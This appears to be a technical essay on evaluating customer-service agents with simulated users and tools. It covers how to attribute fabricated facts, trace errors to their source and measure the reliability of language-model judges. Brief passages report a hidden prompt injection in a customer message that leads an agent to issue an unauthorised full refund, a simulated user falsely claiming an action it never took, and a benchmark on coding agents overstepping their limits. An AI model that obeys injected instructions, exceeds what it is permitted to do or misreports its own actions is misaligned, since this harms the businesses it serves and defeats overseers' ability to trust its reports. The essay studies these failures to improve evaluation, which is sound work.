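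The banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* handle this with conditional rules. In one example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The simulated user has this fact from the start but mentions it only when the rule applies. A judge also needs to see these rules, because otherwise the card in the jacket looks like something the simulated user made up.

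### Is the script the right standard?

All of these methods except the check in *AppWorld-UL* judge what a simulated user says mainly by its instructions. But real customers don't have instructions, and *Lost in Simulation* found that they cause more errors than simulated users do, so a user that follows its script perfectly may be a poor imitation of a person. Jain and Sandhu accept this objection and cite *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) as further evidence that simulated users differ from real ones. They say their score measures whether the user carried out its assigned role, and warn that a high-scoring user may still underrepresent dialects, accessibility needs or hostile customers.

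Realism is hard to judge directly. Gholami and colleagues had one language model rate both their simulated users and a set of dialogues written by people. Even after they removed one-line items from the human set, the simulated users scored higher, at 0.851 against 0.772 overall and 0.766 against 0.610 for realism. The human dialogues were shorter and came from a different assistant and set of tools, so Gholami and colleagues don't conclude that their simulated users are more realistic than people. But a judge that gives people low marks for realism is a bad guide to whether a made-up detail is something a person would say.

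The script is useful because it makes the test the same for every agent. If Maya misremembers her order number with one agent but not with another, the second agent has an easier task, however realistic the mistake is. The script also gives the judge something definite to check. For most invented details, a judge can't clearly tell whether a real customer would say them, because real customers say all sorts of things.

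A simulated user can also follow its script and still say something false. In one banking task in *τ-Knowledge*, the system reports that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents accept the claim and apply the credits without checking. The claim appears to come from the user's instructions, which would make it part of the test rather than a user hallucination. If the user model had made up the same claim, it would be a hallucination, but the agent would still be wrong to apply the credits without checking.

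The script is the better standard for the user hallucination label, because the label is meant to show whether the simulator added something to the test. The label can't show whether the test resembles real customer service. Designers can make the test more realistic by writing human mistakes into the scenarios, ideally as often as they occur in real transcripts, but they will only include the mistakes they know about and will need conversations with real people to find the others.

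## Whose fabrication is it when one error leads to another?

Each party in a simulated dialogue acts on what the others say, so a false order number from the simulated user can reappear in the agent's tool call, the tool's reply and the refund. An evaluator then has to work out which party made something up, which is what the two labels record. The evaluator also has to work out whose mistake caused the run to fail, and it is often a different party's.

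### Four chains in Maya's conversation

Suppose the simulated user gives Maya Lind's order number as 7713 instead of 7731. The agent asks the lookup tool for order 7713, a blender bought by Maya Lind. The system facts contain no such order, but the simulated tool returns one with a price of $65 and delivery on 6 May. The agent offers Maya a $65 refund, she agrees, and the refund tool reports success. The run fails because the expected outcome was an $80 refund on order 7731.

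The user and the tool both made something up, so both labels should be 1. The agent acted reasonably on what it was told. The user's mistake came first, but the run could still have succeeded if the tool had returned an error saying there was no order 7713. The agent could then have asked Maya to check the number, and the simulated user has the right one in its file.

The chain can also start elsewhere:

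| First error | What follows | Who introduced something false | Who innocently repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives 7713 | The tool invents a matching order, and the agent refunds it | Simulated user and simulated tool | Agent |
| Maya gives 7731, but the agent looks up 7713 | The tool invents a matching order, and the agent refunds it | Agent and simulated tool | Nobody |
| The agent looks up 7731, but the tool returns the record under the number 7713 | The agent requests a refund on 7713 | Simulated tool | Agent |
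| The tool returns a 30-day refund window, but the agent tells Maya it is 60 days | Maya says she still has 60 days | Agent | Simulated user |

In the third chain, a careful agent would notice that the tool's number differs from Maya's and ask about it. The agent may therefore share the blame for the failure, but it didn't invent the number.

In the fourth chain, Maya can't see the tool's replies and has nothing about refund windows in her file. The agent is her only source, so the user label should be 0. Her order number is different, because her file contains the correct one. If the agent misquoted it and she repeated the error, her statement would be inconsistent with the user facts, even though the agent said it first.

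### Why the invented order can pass as supported

Chuang and colleagues count a tool's reply as supported if it is based on the system facts or the agent's request. In the first chain, the request already contains the number 7713, the blender and Maya's name. If the tool replies only that order 7713 is a blender bought by Maya Lind, a judge that applies the definition literally would set h_tool to 0, because all of those details come from the request. But the order doesn't exist, and the reply makes it look to the agent as if a database has confirmed the user's mistake.

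The price and delivery date would reveal the tool's fabrication, since neither is in the request. A tool that invents fewer details is harder to catch but can do the same damage, because the agent may issue a refund as long as the tool reports that the order exists.

Once the tool reports that the refund succeeded, the state tracker may add the invented order 7713 to the proxy state, and any later lookup will be consistent with it.

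Evaluators can close this loophole by accepting a request as support for the new values the tool is asked to write, but not as evidence that a record exists.

### When the user has its own tools

The simulated user in the telecom tests operates a mock phone, so it can also make false claims about what it has done on the phone. Jain and Sandhu report a run in which the model playing the user wrote, "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now", without making the tool call. The agent still passed that run. In another conversation, the same model said that a picture message had been sent, although the last relevant check had returned a failure.

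These are user hallucinations, even though the false claims are about the phone. No tool returned false information. If the agent then said that airplane mode was now off, it would be repeating the user's claim.

A judge that reads only the chat would have no reason to doubt either claim. It must also see the user's tool calls, their results and, ideally, the phone's state after each call. A program can then check whether a claimed action has a matching call. If a language model also simulated the phone, the judge would need to check the phone's replies against its state. Otherwise, it could blame the user for accurately reporting a reading that the simulated phone had invented, which is a tool hallucination.

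Jain and Sandhu also checked users without a judge, by comparing their tool calls in 658 telecom runs with the changes each task required. A required change was missing in 54 runs. In 23 of these, the user had passed every criterion set for the language-model judge. In 20, the judge had applied a criterion directly relevant to the missing action and passed the user on it. Some of these users may not have been at fault, for example because the agent never asked them to act. But the result is a good reason to check actions against the log instead of relying on a judge.

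### Evidence that the judge never receives

An incomplete record can also make a true statement look invented. The success judge used by Gholami and colleagues is given only the tool replies for the request it is scoring, so it labelled the wallet balances from an earlier request as fabricated. They searched the judge's explanations for words such as "fabricated" and "hallucination" and found these allegations in 7.3% of failed first requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. A first request has no earlier evidence to leave out, so the higher figure for follow-ups may mean that missing evidence led to some false allegations.

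All nine agents in the benchmark scored lower on follow-ups than on first requests, by about 8.5 percentage points on average. If missing evidence caused all of the extra allegations, and each allegation turned a success into a failure, missing evidence would account for about 4 of those points. Gholami and colleagues haven't measured the real effect, but it is probably smaller, since some of the allegations must be correct and some of the answers would have failed anyway.

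They also describe a case in which the judge had the tool's reply but relied on it too much. A user planning a meeting for 11:00 Central Time on 30 September 2026 asked for the Pacific time. The tool ignored daylight saving time and returned 8:00. The agent gave the correct answer, 9:00, and the judge failed it for contradicting the tool.

The judge followed its instructions to check facts against the tool results. That works for finding agent hallucinations when the tools are reliable. To find tool hallucinations, a judge has to compare the tool's reply with something outside the conversation, such as the system facts or, in this case, the rules for daylight saving time. Otherwise, it may mark down an agent for stopping a tool's error from spreading.

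### A missing category for the simulated tool

The goal judge of Chuang and colleagues has three possible verdicts: the goal was completed, the user caused the failure, or the agent did. Suppose Maya gives the right order number, but the tool wrongly reports that the blender arrived on 3 April. Going by that date, more than 30 days have passed, so the agent correctly refuses the refund. The run fails, though neither the user nor the agent caused the failure. The judge may well choose agent error, since the agent's refusal is the visible departure from the expected outcome.

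In the chain that starts with the user's 7713, the judge can choose user error. That label is partly right, but it leaves out the tool's contribution.

The separate hallucination judge partly solves this problem, because evaluators can re-examine every failed run in which h_tool is 1. There should be few such runs, since the default tool hallucination rate is 1.33%, but they could make up a noticeable share of a strong agent's failures. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort fails 14.24% of its runs. If the 1.33% rate applied to those runs and every tool hallucination caused a failure, the simulated tool would be responsible for about one failure in eleven. Any fabrication that the judge missed would still be attributed to the agent or the user.

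Yano and colleagues give their judge a third culprit, the evaluation framework. They compared their Japanese benchmark with a machine-translated version that had no human review or corrected tasks, using GLM-5.2 as both agent and user:

| Version | Failed runs | Agent | User | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated, then adapted, reviewed and corrected | 85 | 34 | 43 | 8 |
| Machine-translated only | 111 | 34 | 15 | 62 |

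Most of the framework failures happened because the tool descriptions were in Japanese while the code still expected arguments in English. Without the third category, the judge would have had to attribute all 62 to the agent or the user. *CUEing User Simulators* also separates out failures caused by the test environment.

These benchmarks use coded tools, so their third category mostly covers faults in the set-up. A benchmark with model-written tools would do better to list the simulated tool, the state tracker and the scenario separately, because the tool needs a stricter prompt, the tracker a better model, and the scenario file a correction.

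### How well can a model find the original error?

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find the step at which an agent's run went wrong. Their benchmark has 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps per run. The runs cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. Of these, 443 contain a hallucination that led to a wrong answer, and 250 do not.

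They define the responsible step by asking what would have happened without the error. Let y(τ) be the answer from run τ, y\* the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the same run with step t corrected and the later steps played out again. Then

H(τ) = {t : y(τ) ≠ y\* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y\*}

t\* = min H(τ).

H(τ) is the set of steps where a correction would have made the run succeed, and t\*, the step held responsible, is the earliest of them. In Maya's first chain, H(τ) contains both the user's wrong number and the tool's invented order. The user's message came first, so only that message is held responsible under this definition, even though the tool also fabricated information.

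Ten annotators applied this idea by reading the runs and tracing each error to its source, with help from model-written solutions. Finding the source is hard for people too. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases, compared with 98.9% on whether there was a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues then gave 13 models the question and the full run. The table shows how often the models chose the right step.

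| Type of error | Best model | Average of five proprietary models | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 31.3% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 34.6% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 54.9% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 61.6% | 47.9% | 7.4% |
| Tool use | 19.4% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| All | 41.1% | 35.7% | 8.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 41.1%. The paper's abstract and introduction give its tool-use score as 11.6%, but the results table shows that this is the average for the proprietary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6% on tool use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 19.4%.

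Longer runs were harder. GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Showing it the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but more than tripled the input it had to process.

These figures probably understate how well models would do on ordinary runs, because the researchers removed every run on which four judge models agreed about both the verdict and the step, leaving the difficult ones. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are likely to be better.

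More importantly, the study is about agent hallucination, and its tool-use errors are the agent's own: missing calls, wrong arguments, unnecessary calls and conflicting calls. Each step also combines the agent's call with the tool's reply, so even a judge that picked the right step wouldn't have shown which was at fault. The 11.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how well judges detect fabrications by simulated tools.

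Assigning the two labels should also be easier than finding the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right party, because each party acts several times.

In an example closer to a simulated dialogue, an agent trying to identify a bird in a BBC Earth video asked a human, who answered that it was a king penguin when it was a rockhopper. The agent accepted the answer and repeated it two steps later. The annotators placed the error at the step where the human's claim entered the run, but DeepSeek-V3.1 placed it at the final answer. If judges make the same mistake in simulated customer service, they will tend to blame the agent for errors that the simulators introduced, because the agent is usually the one that acts on them.

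### Following a claim back to its source

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, trace a statement backwards through a conversation. In one airline dialogue, the agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent bases this claim on an earlier message, where it decided that the customer was eligible. It made that decision by combining the customer's health reason with an insurance entry in a tool's reply, which it had found using the customer's ID.

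A method that searches the whole conversation in a single pass picked the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The search stopped at a nearby message and missed the original source, a failure Tang and colleagues call "provenance collapse". Their method repeats the search from each message it finds. On 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%, depending on the model.

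The method would need changes before it could assign the two simulator labels. It explains only what the agent says, and it stops when it reaches a user message. If Maya repeated the agent's false 60-day window and the agent then relied on her message, she would look like the source. When the method reaches a tool's reply, it goes on to trace the values in the agent's request. In the first chain, it would therefore pass over the invented order and trace the error to Maya's wrong number.

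A simpler approach is to keep a list of what each party has revealed. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, do this for facts that the user gives the agent. If a simulated customer asks to fly to Sydney, the list shows the destination as revealed but not the departure city or date. When the customer gives Melbourne as the departure city, that is added too. If the agent then books a flight without asking for the date, the date counts as invented, even if it is right. The automatic labels agreed with human judgment 89% of the time. A similar list could cover the simulated user and tools, but it would need separate columns for the information each is allowed to use.

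### Changing the error and running the conversation again

Tracing shows where a claim came from but not whether it caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues for changing a step and rerunning the rest. In its example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. Blaming the refund call would be a mistake because the agent had decided to issue the refund one step earlier. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) also edits each suspected hallucination and resumes the run, accepting it as the cause only if the edit turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

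When several corrections would rescue a run, evaluators need a rule for choosing among them. The prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives priority to the step where a mistake originated over later steps that repeat it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) has a similar rule for errors that spread through data, but one of its tie-breaks selects the first point that blocked recovery. Both rules are sensible, but they assign the failure in Maya's first chain to different steps. The earliest error is the user's wrong number, whereas recovery became unlikely only when the tool invented an order.

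The choice matters because developers use the result to decide what to fix. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which disturbs different stages of an agent's tool use, warns that a visible failure can suggest the wrong repair when its cause is at an earlier stage. Repairs at the stage identified by its labels fixed 72.4% of failed cases, but more than a quarter remained unresolved.

### A procedure for tracing facts

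The following procedure combines these methods and has not been tested as a whole. It first identifies the fabrications, then checks whether they caused the failure.

1. Save the full record, including the scenario, the persona, every tool call by the agent or user, every reply, and the state after each call.
2. List the checkable claims in each message, such as order numbers, prices, dates and completed actions. Record what an agent's request asks for separately from what it asserts.
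3. Find where each claim first appeared, and who said it.
4. Check whether that speaker was entitled to it, using only the facts available to the speaker at that moment. If not, record a fabrication by that speaker.
5. Go through the later mentions. A speaker who relied on an earlier message is an innocent repeater, unless the speaker's own facts contradict the claim. A simulated tool always has the state to check, so it can't excuse an invented order by pointing to the agent's request.
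6. Set the user, tool and agent labels from these entries, and keep the turn number with each one.
7. If the run failed, correct each fabrication in turn and run the rest of the conversation again several times. Do the same with the errors left in, for comparison.

Step 4 requires knowing the speaker's role as well as the facts. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which studies multi-agent systems, has a separate category for content that may be correct but comes from the wrong agent. Maya makes the same kind of error when she gives the correct delivery date before anyone has told her what it is.

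For the first chain, the main entries would be:

| Claim | First stated by | Was the speaker entitled to it? | Repeated by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's order number is 7713 | Simulated user | No, her file has 7731 | Agent | User hallucination |
| The database contains order 7713 | Simulated tool | No, the state has no such order | Agent | Tool hallucination |
| The order cost $65 | Simulated tool | No | Agent, simulated user | Tool hallucination |
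| The refund succeeded | Simulated tool | No, there was no order to refund | Agent, state tracker | Tool hallucination |

In the ledger, the agent only repeats errors, so it gets no hallucination label. The ledger also shows that correcting the user's number might have prevented all three of the tool's fabrications, which a pair of yes-or-no labels would miss.

For step 7, the effect of fabrication k is

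Δ_k = P(success | k corrected) − P(success | k left in).

The comparison with uncorrected reruns is necessary because the models' replies vary, so a run that failed once might succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. In the first chain, Δ should be large for both the wrong number and the invented order, if the agent would ask Maya to check a number it couldn't find.

The main difficulty is the number of claims. The shoe search published by Chuang and colleagues returned about 50 values in one reply, and each would need an entry. A program can match order numbers and prices, but recognising paraphrases and implied claims requires a model, which will make mistakes. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's work, tracking what users had implied was one of the main sources of error. An evaluator can save work by tracing only the values that someone later used, but will then miss harmless fabrications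 and report a lower hallucination rate.

Reruns also take a lot of computation. If a failed run has two suspected errors, rerunning it ten times with only the first corrected, ten times with only the second corrected, and ten times with neither corrected adds 30 partial conversations. Even then, a difference between three and six successes out of ten could easily be chance. It makes sense to reserve this step for failed runs that contain a fabrication.

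The procedure cannot always identify a single responsible party. In the first chain, correcting either the user or the tool could prevent the failure, so recording both is better than forcing a choice. *RecordRoute* (2026) has a suitable format, whose answer key can accept more than one responsible party and more than one step.

The opposite problem occurs when each of two errors is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the user falsely says she has already received her refund, and the tool falsely reports a 14-day window. Correcting either error alone wouldn't prevent the failure, so H(τ) is empty and no step is responsible under the definition of Liu and colleagues. The evaluator would have to correct both together. *Tracing the Cascade* allows this by testing sets of suspected hallucinations.

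Omissions are harder to trace because they leave no false value in the ledger to follow. If the tool leaves an earlier refund out of Maya's order record, the judge will find the error only by comparing the whole reply with the saved state. The procedure also can't settle what counts as a fabrication when the scenario doesn't specify it. If the designers haven't decided whether the simulated user may invent a postcode, two evaluators can trace the postcode to the same message and still label it differently.

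## How reliable are the judges that assign the two labels?

Both hallucination rates come from a judge that can be wrong. To check it, Chuang and colleagues randomly sampled 50 conversations from their test scenarios and had two domain experts label each one independently. They report three-way agreement, the share of conversations where both experts and the judge gave the same label.

| Label | Three-way agreement |
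|---|---|
| Tool hallucination | 94.7% |
| User hallucination | 94.7% |
| Goal completion | 82.7% |

The paper's abstract reports agreement above 90%. Agreement is that high for the two hallucination labels but lower for goal completion, which determines the agent's score.

The percentages also don't fit the description, since 94.7% of 50 conversations is 47.35. A sample of 75 would fit, with agreement on 71 conversations for each hallucination label and 62 for goal completion. A sample of 50 would also fit if the percentages are averages over the three pairs of raters, because 142 of 150 pairwise comparisons is 94.7% and 124 of 150 is 82.7%. In that case, all three raters agreed on 46 conversations (92%) for each hallucination label and only 37 (74%) for goal completion.

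A three-way agreement figure reflects both how often the experts agree with each other and how often the judge agrees with them. If the experts disagree about a conversation, that conversation lowers the figure whatever the judge answered.

### Why agreement says little about a rare label

At the default rates of 1.33% and 0.67%, 50 conversations should contain about 0.7 tool hallucinations and 0.3 user hallucinations. The sample has roughly an even chance of containing no tool hallucinations and a 71% chance of containing no user hallucinations. A judge that always answered "no" would agree with accurate experts about 99% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the real judge.

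For each label, the raters disagreed on three or four conversations, and in each of those at least one rater marked a hallucination that another did not. The judge was probably not the one marking it every time, because at its usual rates the chance of it flagging three or more conversations out of 50 is about 3% for tools and 0.5% for users. In some of these cases, an expert probably marked a hallucination that the judge did not. The expert may have been wrong, or may have interpreted "not supported" more broadly than the judge's prompt defines it. But the sample is compatible with a true rate several times the reported one, and Chuang and colleagues could settle this by publishing the individual labels.

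### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Two numbers describe a judge better than agreement does. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean conversations that it passes. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a tool hallucination, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 conversations it would give these results:

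| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucination | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Contains none | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 97.8% of conversations correctly, but only 29% of the conversations it flags contain a hallucination. There are 99 clean conversations for every one with a hallucination, so a 2% error rate on the clean ones produces about two false flags for every real hallucination. As a result, the judge flags 2.8% of conversations, nearly three times the true rate.

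Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if both raters answered at random while keeping their actual rates of "yes" and "no". In the example, P_o is 0.978 and P_e is 0.963, so κ is 0.41. A judge that always answers "no" correctly gets a κ of 0.

Gholami and colleagues report κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, for two judges. Their success judge agrees with human labels at a respectable κ of 0.68, and this figure is informative because agents succeed on 55–70% of requests, so both answers are common. Their rule-based detector of defects in user messages does much worse. It picked one message over the other in only 47 of 120 pairs and matched the human choice in 32 of those 47 (68%), but chance alone would have given about 59%, so κ is 0.23. Neither figure measures the reliability of the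 two hallucination labels, since the success judge scores the agent and the detector doesn't check facts.

Raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is, even when the label is common. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language-model judges with human answers on MT-Bench, an older test of chat assistants, and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The best judge agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51.

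Kappa can also be misleading when a label is rare. The same judge from the example would score 0.78 instead of 0.41 if half the conversations contained hallucinations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, reports an extreme case. Gemini-3-Flash reached κ = 0.85 against human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that agents seldom commit. Raw agreement on those two was high, but there were so few positive cases that a few disagreements brought kappa down to about zero. A kappa near zero on 50 conversations could therefore mean either that the judge is useless or that the sample contained no hallucinations.

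Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend dropping kappa for choosing judges and using Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses or always gives the same answer, and it doesn't change with how common the label is. It is also the fraction of a real difference between two agents or simulators that appears in the judge's figures. If one simulator hallucinates 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with J = 0.6 will show a gap of about 6 points. In one case, a judge that caught 76% of violations and passed 85% of clean items had a higher J than one that caught 57% and passed 92% (0.61 against 0.49), although the second judge had higher accuracy.

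When hallucination labels are this rare, though, a small change in J can accompany a large change in the share of flags that are correct. Raising the example judge's specificity from 98% to 99% adds only 0.01 to J, but it halves the false alarms and raises the share of correct flags from 29% to 45%. Anyone acting on individual flags therefore needs to see that share as well as J.

### Recovering the true rate

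An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the rate it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. If θ is the true rate and p the share of conversations flagged, then on average

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

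and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 = 0.01, which is the 1% that the example started with.

Chuang and colleagues don't report a sensitivity or specificity for either label, but their low rate of tool hallucination suggests that the judge rarely flags it when it hasn't occurred. A judge with 98% specificity would flag about 2% of conversations even if the simulated tools never hallucinated. Theirs flags 1.33%, so its specificity for tool hallucination is probably close to 99% or better.

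Its sensitivity could be almost anything above zero. It isn't zero, because both rates rose when the researchers deleted facts from the scenarios, but that experiment doesn't show how many fabrications the judge missed. If it raises no false alarms at all, the true rate is 1.33% divided by the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | True tool hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
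| 25% | 5.3% |

The last row would be very different from the paper's "near-zero" rate, and the human check does not rule it out.

The correction also has a margin of error, which Lee and colleagues give as a variance:

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of conversations the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and hallucinated conversations that people labelled to measure its errors. With 510 scored conversations and 50 labelled ones of each kind, the standard error in the example is 2.7 percentage points, while the true rate is only 1%. Labelling 500 clean conversations instead of 50 still leaves a standard error of 1.2 points. So the formula can't give a precise estimate of such a rare event from a judge with 98% specificity. It is more useful for showing that the uncertainty is large.

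When θ is small, the sensitivity term in the variance nearly vanishes, so most of the labelling effort should go to clean conversations. In the example, the best split for estimating the overall rate is about 35 clean conversations for every one with a hallucination. However, this split is very poor for finding out which fabrications the judge misses.

Reusing a judge's error rates from another setting is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B grade biology answers from two models. Its J was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models can make a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected, and in one case it produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. A judge's error rates may also differ between simulators. Chuang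 and colleagues saw more tool hallucinations with a weaker state tracker, but some of that rise could have come from errors that were easier to spot, such as an obviously wrong balance instead of a subtly wrong one.

### What judges miss

Jain and Sandhu's check, which they ran without a judge, gives the best direct evidence that judges miss simulated users' errors. Of the 54 telecom runs in which a required change was missing, the judge had passed 23 on every criterion. It therefore marked at most 31 of the 54 (57%) as failures, and may have done so for unrelated reasons in some of them.

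A missing action is not a false statement, so this isn't a sensitivity for user hallucination. But it shows that a judge can be good enough to rank simulators and still miss many individual faults. Counting the missing actions would change a simulator's telecom score by 0.009 to 0.070 without changing the ranking. In Jain and Sandhu's own small check of the judge, one author, who was not blinded, read ten tasks in full and 50 more criteria and judgments. They say the most important next step is a blinded study with several raters.

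Gurram got a similar result by planting errors. He changed a single argument in an agent's tool call to a value that was wrong but in the correct format. This raised the agents' error rate by 22.0 percentage points, and by 44.7 points when the altered call ran without an error message, as measured by a program with access to the correct tool results. Language-model judges detected only a fraction of the increase, probably because nothing in such a transcript looks wrong. If an agent requests the weather for the wrong city, the tool returns real weather and the agent reports it accurately. A simulated tool that gives Maya's delivery date as 13 May instead of 3 May produces the same kind of transcript, and a judge will catch the error only by looking up the date in the scenario.

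Judges do much better on single tool replies. In *SynthTools* (2025), Castellani, Ye and colleagues generated tens of thousands of simulated tools and used a judge to filter out the unreliable ones. They tested the judge on 200 stress tests, most of which paired a tool call with a deliberately wrong reply, such as one that accepted a start date later than the end date. The judge got only three wrong. On another 498 replies, whose correctness a program could check, it made 15 mistakes, nine of them by being too strict.

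That is a good result from a sound method, but the task was easier than labelling a dialogue. The judge saw only one call, one reply and the tool's specification, with no ten-turn history to search. The researchers had also refined the judge on similar hand-made cases. Their simulator is allowed to invent realistic data when a valid call asks about something outside the supplied facts, so a made-up star rating would count as correct. The test therefore covers replies that break a documented rule or contradict the facts, but not the plausible additions that make tool hallucination hard to judge.

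Judges can be unreliable even after long use in production. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a panel of judges at Meta that had been scoring business agents for more than a year. When auditors first compared its output with independently reviewed labels, its J for failures within the agent's control was −0.022, no better than guessing, although measurements of the individual components had all looked acceptable. J rose to 0.55 over repeated audits and revisions, close to the 0.611 of the company's human review process.

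Luo and Gao also warn that "agreement is not fidelity". Annotators who answer "no" almost every time will mostly agree with each other, and their agreement can fall when they start to find more of the real cases. The two PayPal experts could therefore have agreed on a conversation because both overlooked the same invented shipping charge, which is easy to miss in a reply with 50 values.

### When one model simulates and judges

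By default, Chuang and colleagues use the same model to run the simulation and to judge it. To test whether this matters, they repeated the evaluation of five agents with other models as simulator and judge. The table gives the goal completion rates in percent.

| Agent | GPT-5o in all roles | GPT-5 simulates, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro in all roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 85.76 | 75.78 | 86.59 |
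| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.34 | 71.89 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.08 | 65.79 | 70.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.74 | 62.22 | 68.61 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.64 | 53.75 | 64.59 |

The five agents finish in the same order each time, which strongly supports using the benchmark to rank agents. The judges also show no sign of favouring agents from their own model family, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scores lower as an agent when Gemini fills the other roles than when GPT-5o does.

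The researchers go too far in concluding that the test rules out circular bias, because it covers only goal completion and they report no hallucination rates for the two alternative set-ups. Every agent scores lowest in the middle column, 5 to 12 points below the default. This is the only set-up in which one company's model judges another's simulation, with Gemini judging GPT-5's. Scores recover when Gemini judges its own simulation, so Gemini being a harsh judge can't alone explain the drop. Either GPT-5 was a worse simulator than the other two models, or judges give higher scores to simulations that resemble their own output. A hallucination rate for each column would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

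Evidence from other benchmarks also suggests that crude self-preference isn't the main problem. GPT-OSS-120B judged the nine agents tested by Gholami and colleagues, including itself, and ranked itself last on task success. Zheng and colleagues used one Qwen model as the agent, as the judge of the simulated user and as one of the six simulators under test. As a simulator, it ranked first in all three domains with their own method, but with the standard prompt it ranked below a much smaller Mistral model in two of them.

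Errors that the judge shares with the model it judges are a more serious worry for the hallucination labels. A model invents a 4.6-star rating because it assigns that rating a high probability, and a judge built on the same model will probably do the same. Using a different company's model as the judge should reduce this problem but not remove it, because several models can make the same wrong guess about a tool. Jain and Sandhu sensibly do not test Claude Opus 4.8 as a simulated user, since it writes and applies their criteria.

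Giving the same saved transcripts to several judges isolates the effect of the judge, because any difference in the hallucination rates must then come from the judges. This requires no new simulation. People would then need to read only the conversations on which the judges disagree, plus a sample of the rest to look for fabrications that all the judges missed.

### A better test of the judge

Planted fabrications solve the main problem with a random sample, which is that it contains almost nothing to detect. The evaluator starts with conversations that people have read and found clean, introduces one known error into each, and checks which label the judge assigns. Maya Lind's refund could supply the following cases:

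| Planted change | Correct h_tool | Correct h_user |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives a 14-day refund window | 1 | 0 |
| The tool adds a courier's name that isn't in the system facts | 1 | 0 |
| After the refund, the tool returns the order without it | 1 | 0 |
| Maya gives order 7713, and the tool reports that it doesn't exist | 0 | 1 |
| Maya gives order 7713, and the tool invents a matching order | 1 | 1 |
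| The agent misquotes the window as 60 days, and Maya repeats it | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |

The case in which Maya repeats the agent's mistake is as important as the others, because a judge that flags every false statement would catch all the planted errors but could not tell the simulators apart. For the same reason, each label needs its own confusion table. Conversations with only a tool fabrication count as clean for the user label, and those with only a user fabrication count as clean for the tool label. If the two labels were pooled, the table would not show when a judge detects a fabrication but attributes it to the wrong simulator.

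When an evaluator plants an error by changing a tool reply in a finished transcript, it is better to regenerate the rest of the conversation from that point. Otherwise, the agent's next message will no longer match the reply, and the judge may notice the mismatch instead of the fabrication. The test set should also include invented details that the scenario doesn't mention, because they are harder to catch than contradictions. The evaluator has to decide beforehand which of these count as errors.

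Testing a judge takes a manageable number of conversations. If it catches 80 of 100 planted tool fabrications, its sensitivity for that mix is probably between 71% and 87%. Showing that its specificity is above 99% takes about 300 clean conversations with no false alarms, six times as many as the PayPal experts read. Each label needs about 100 positives of its own, but the same clean conversations can be used for both.

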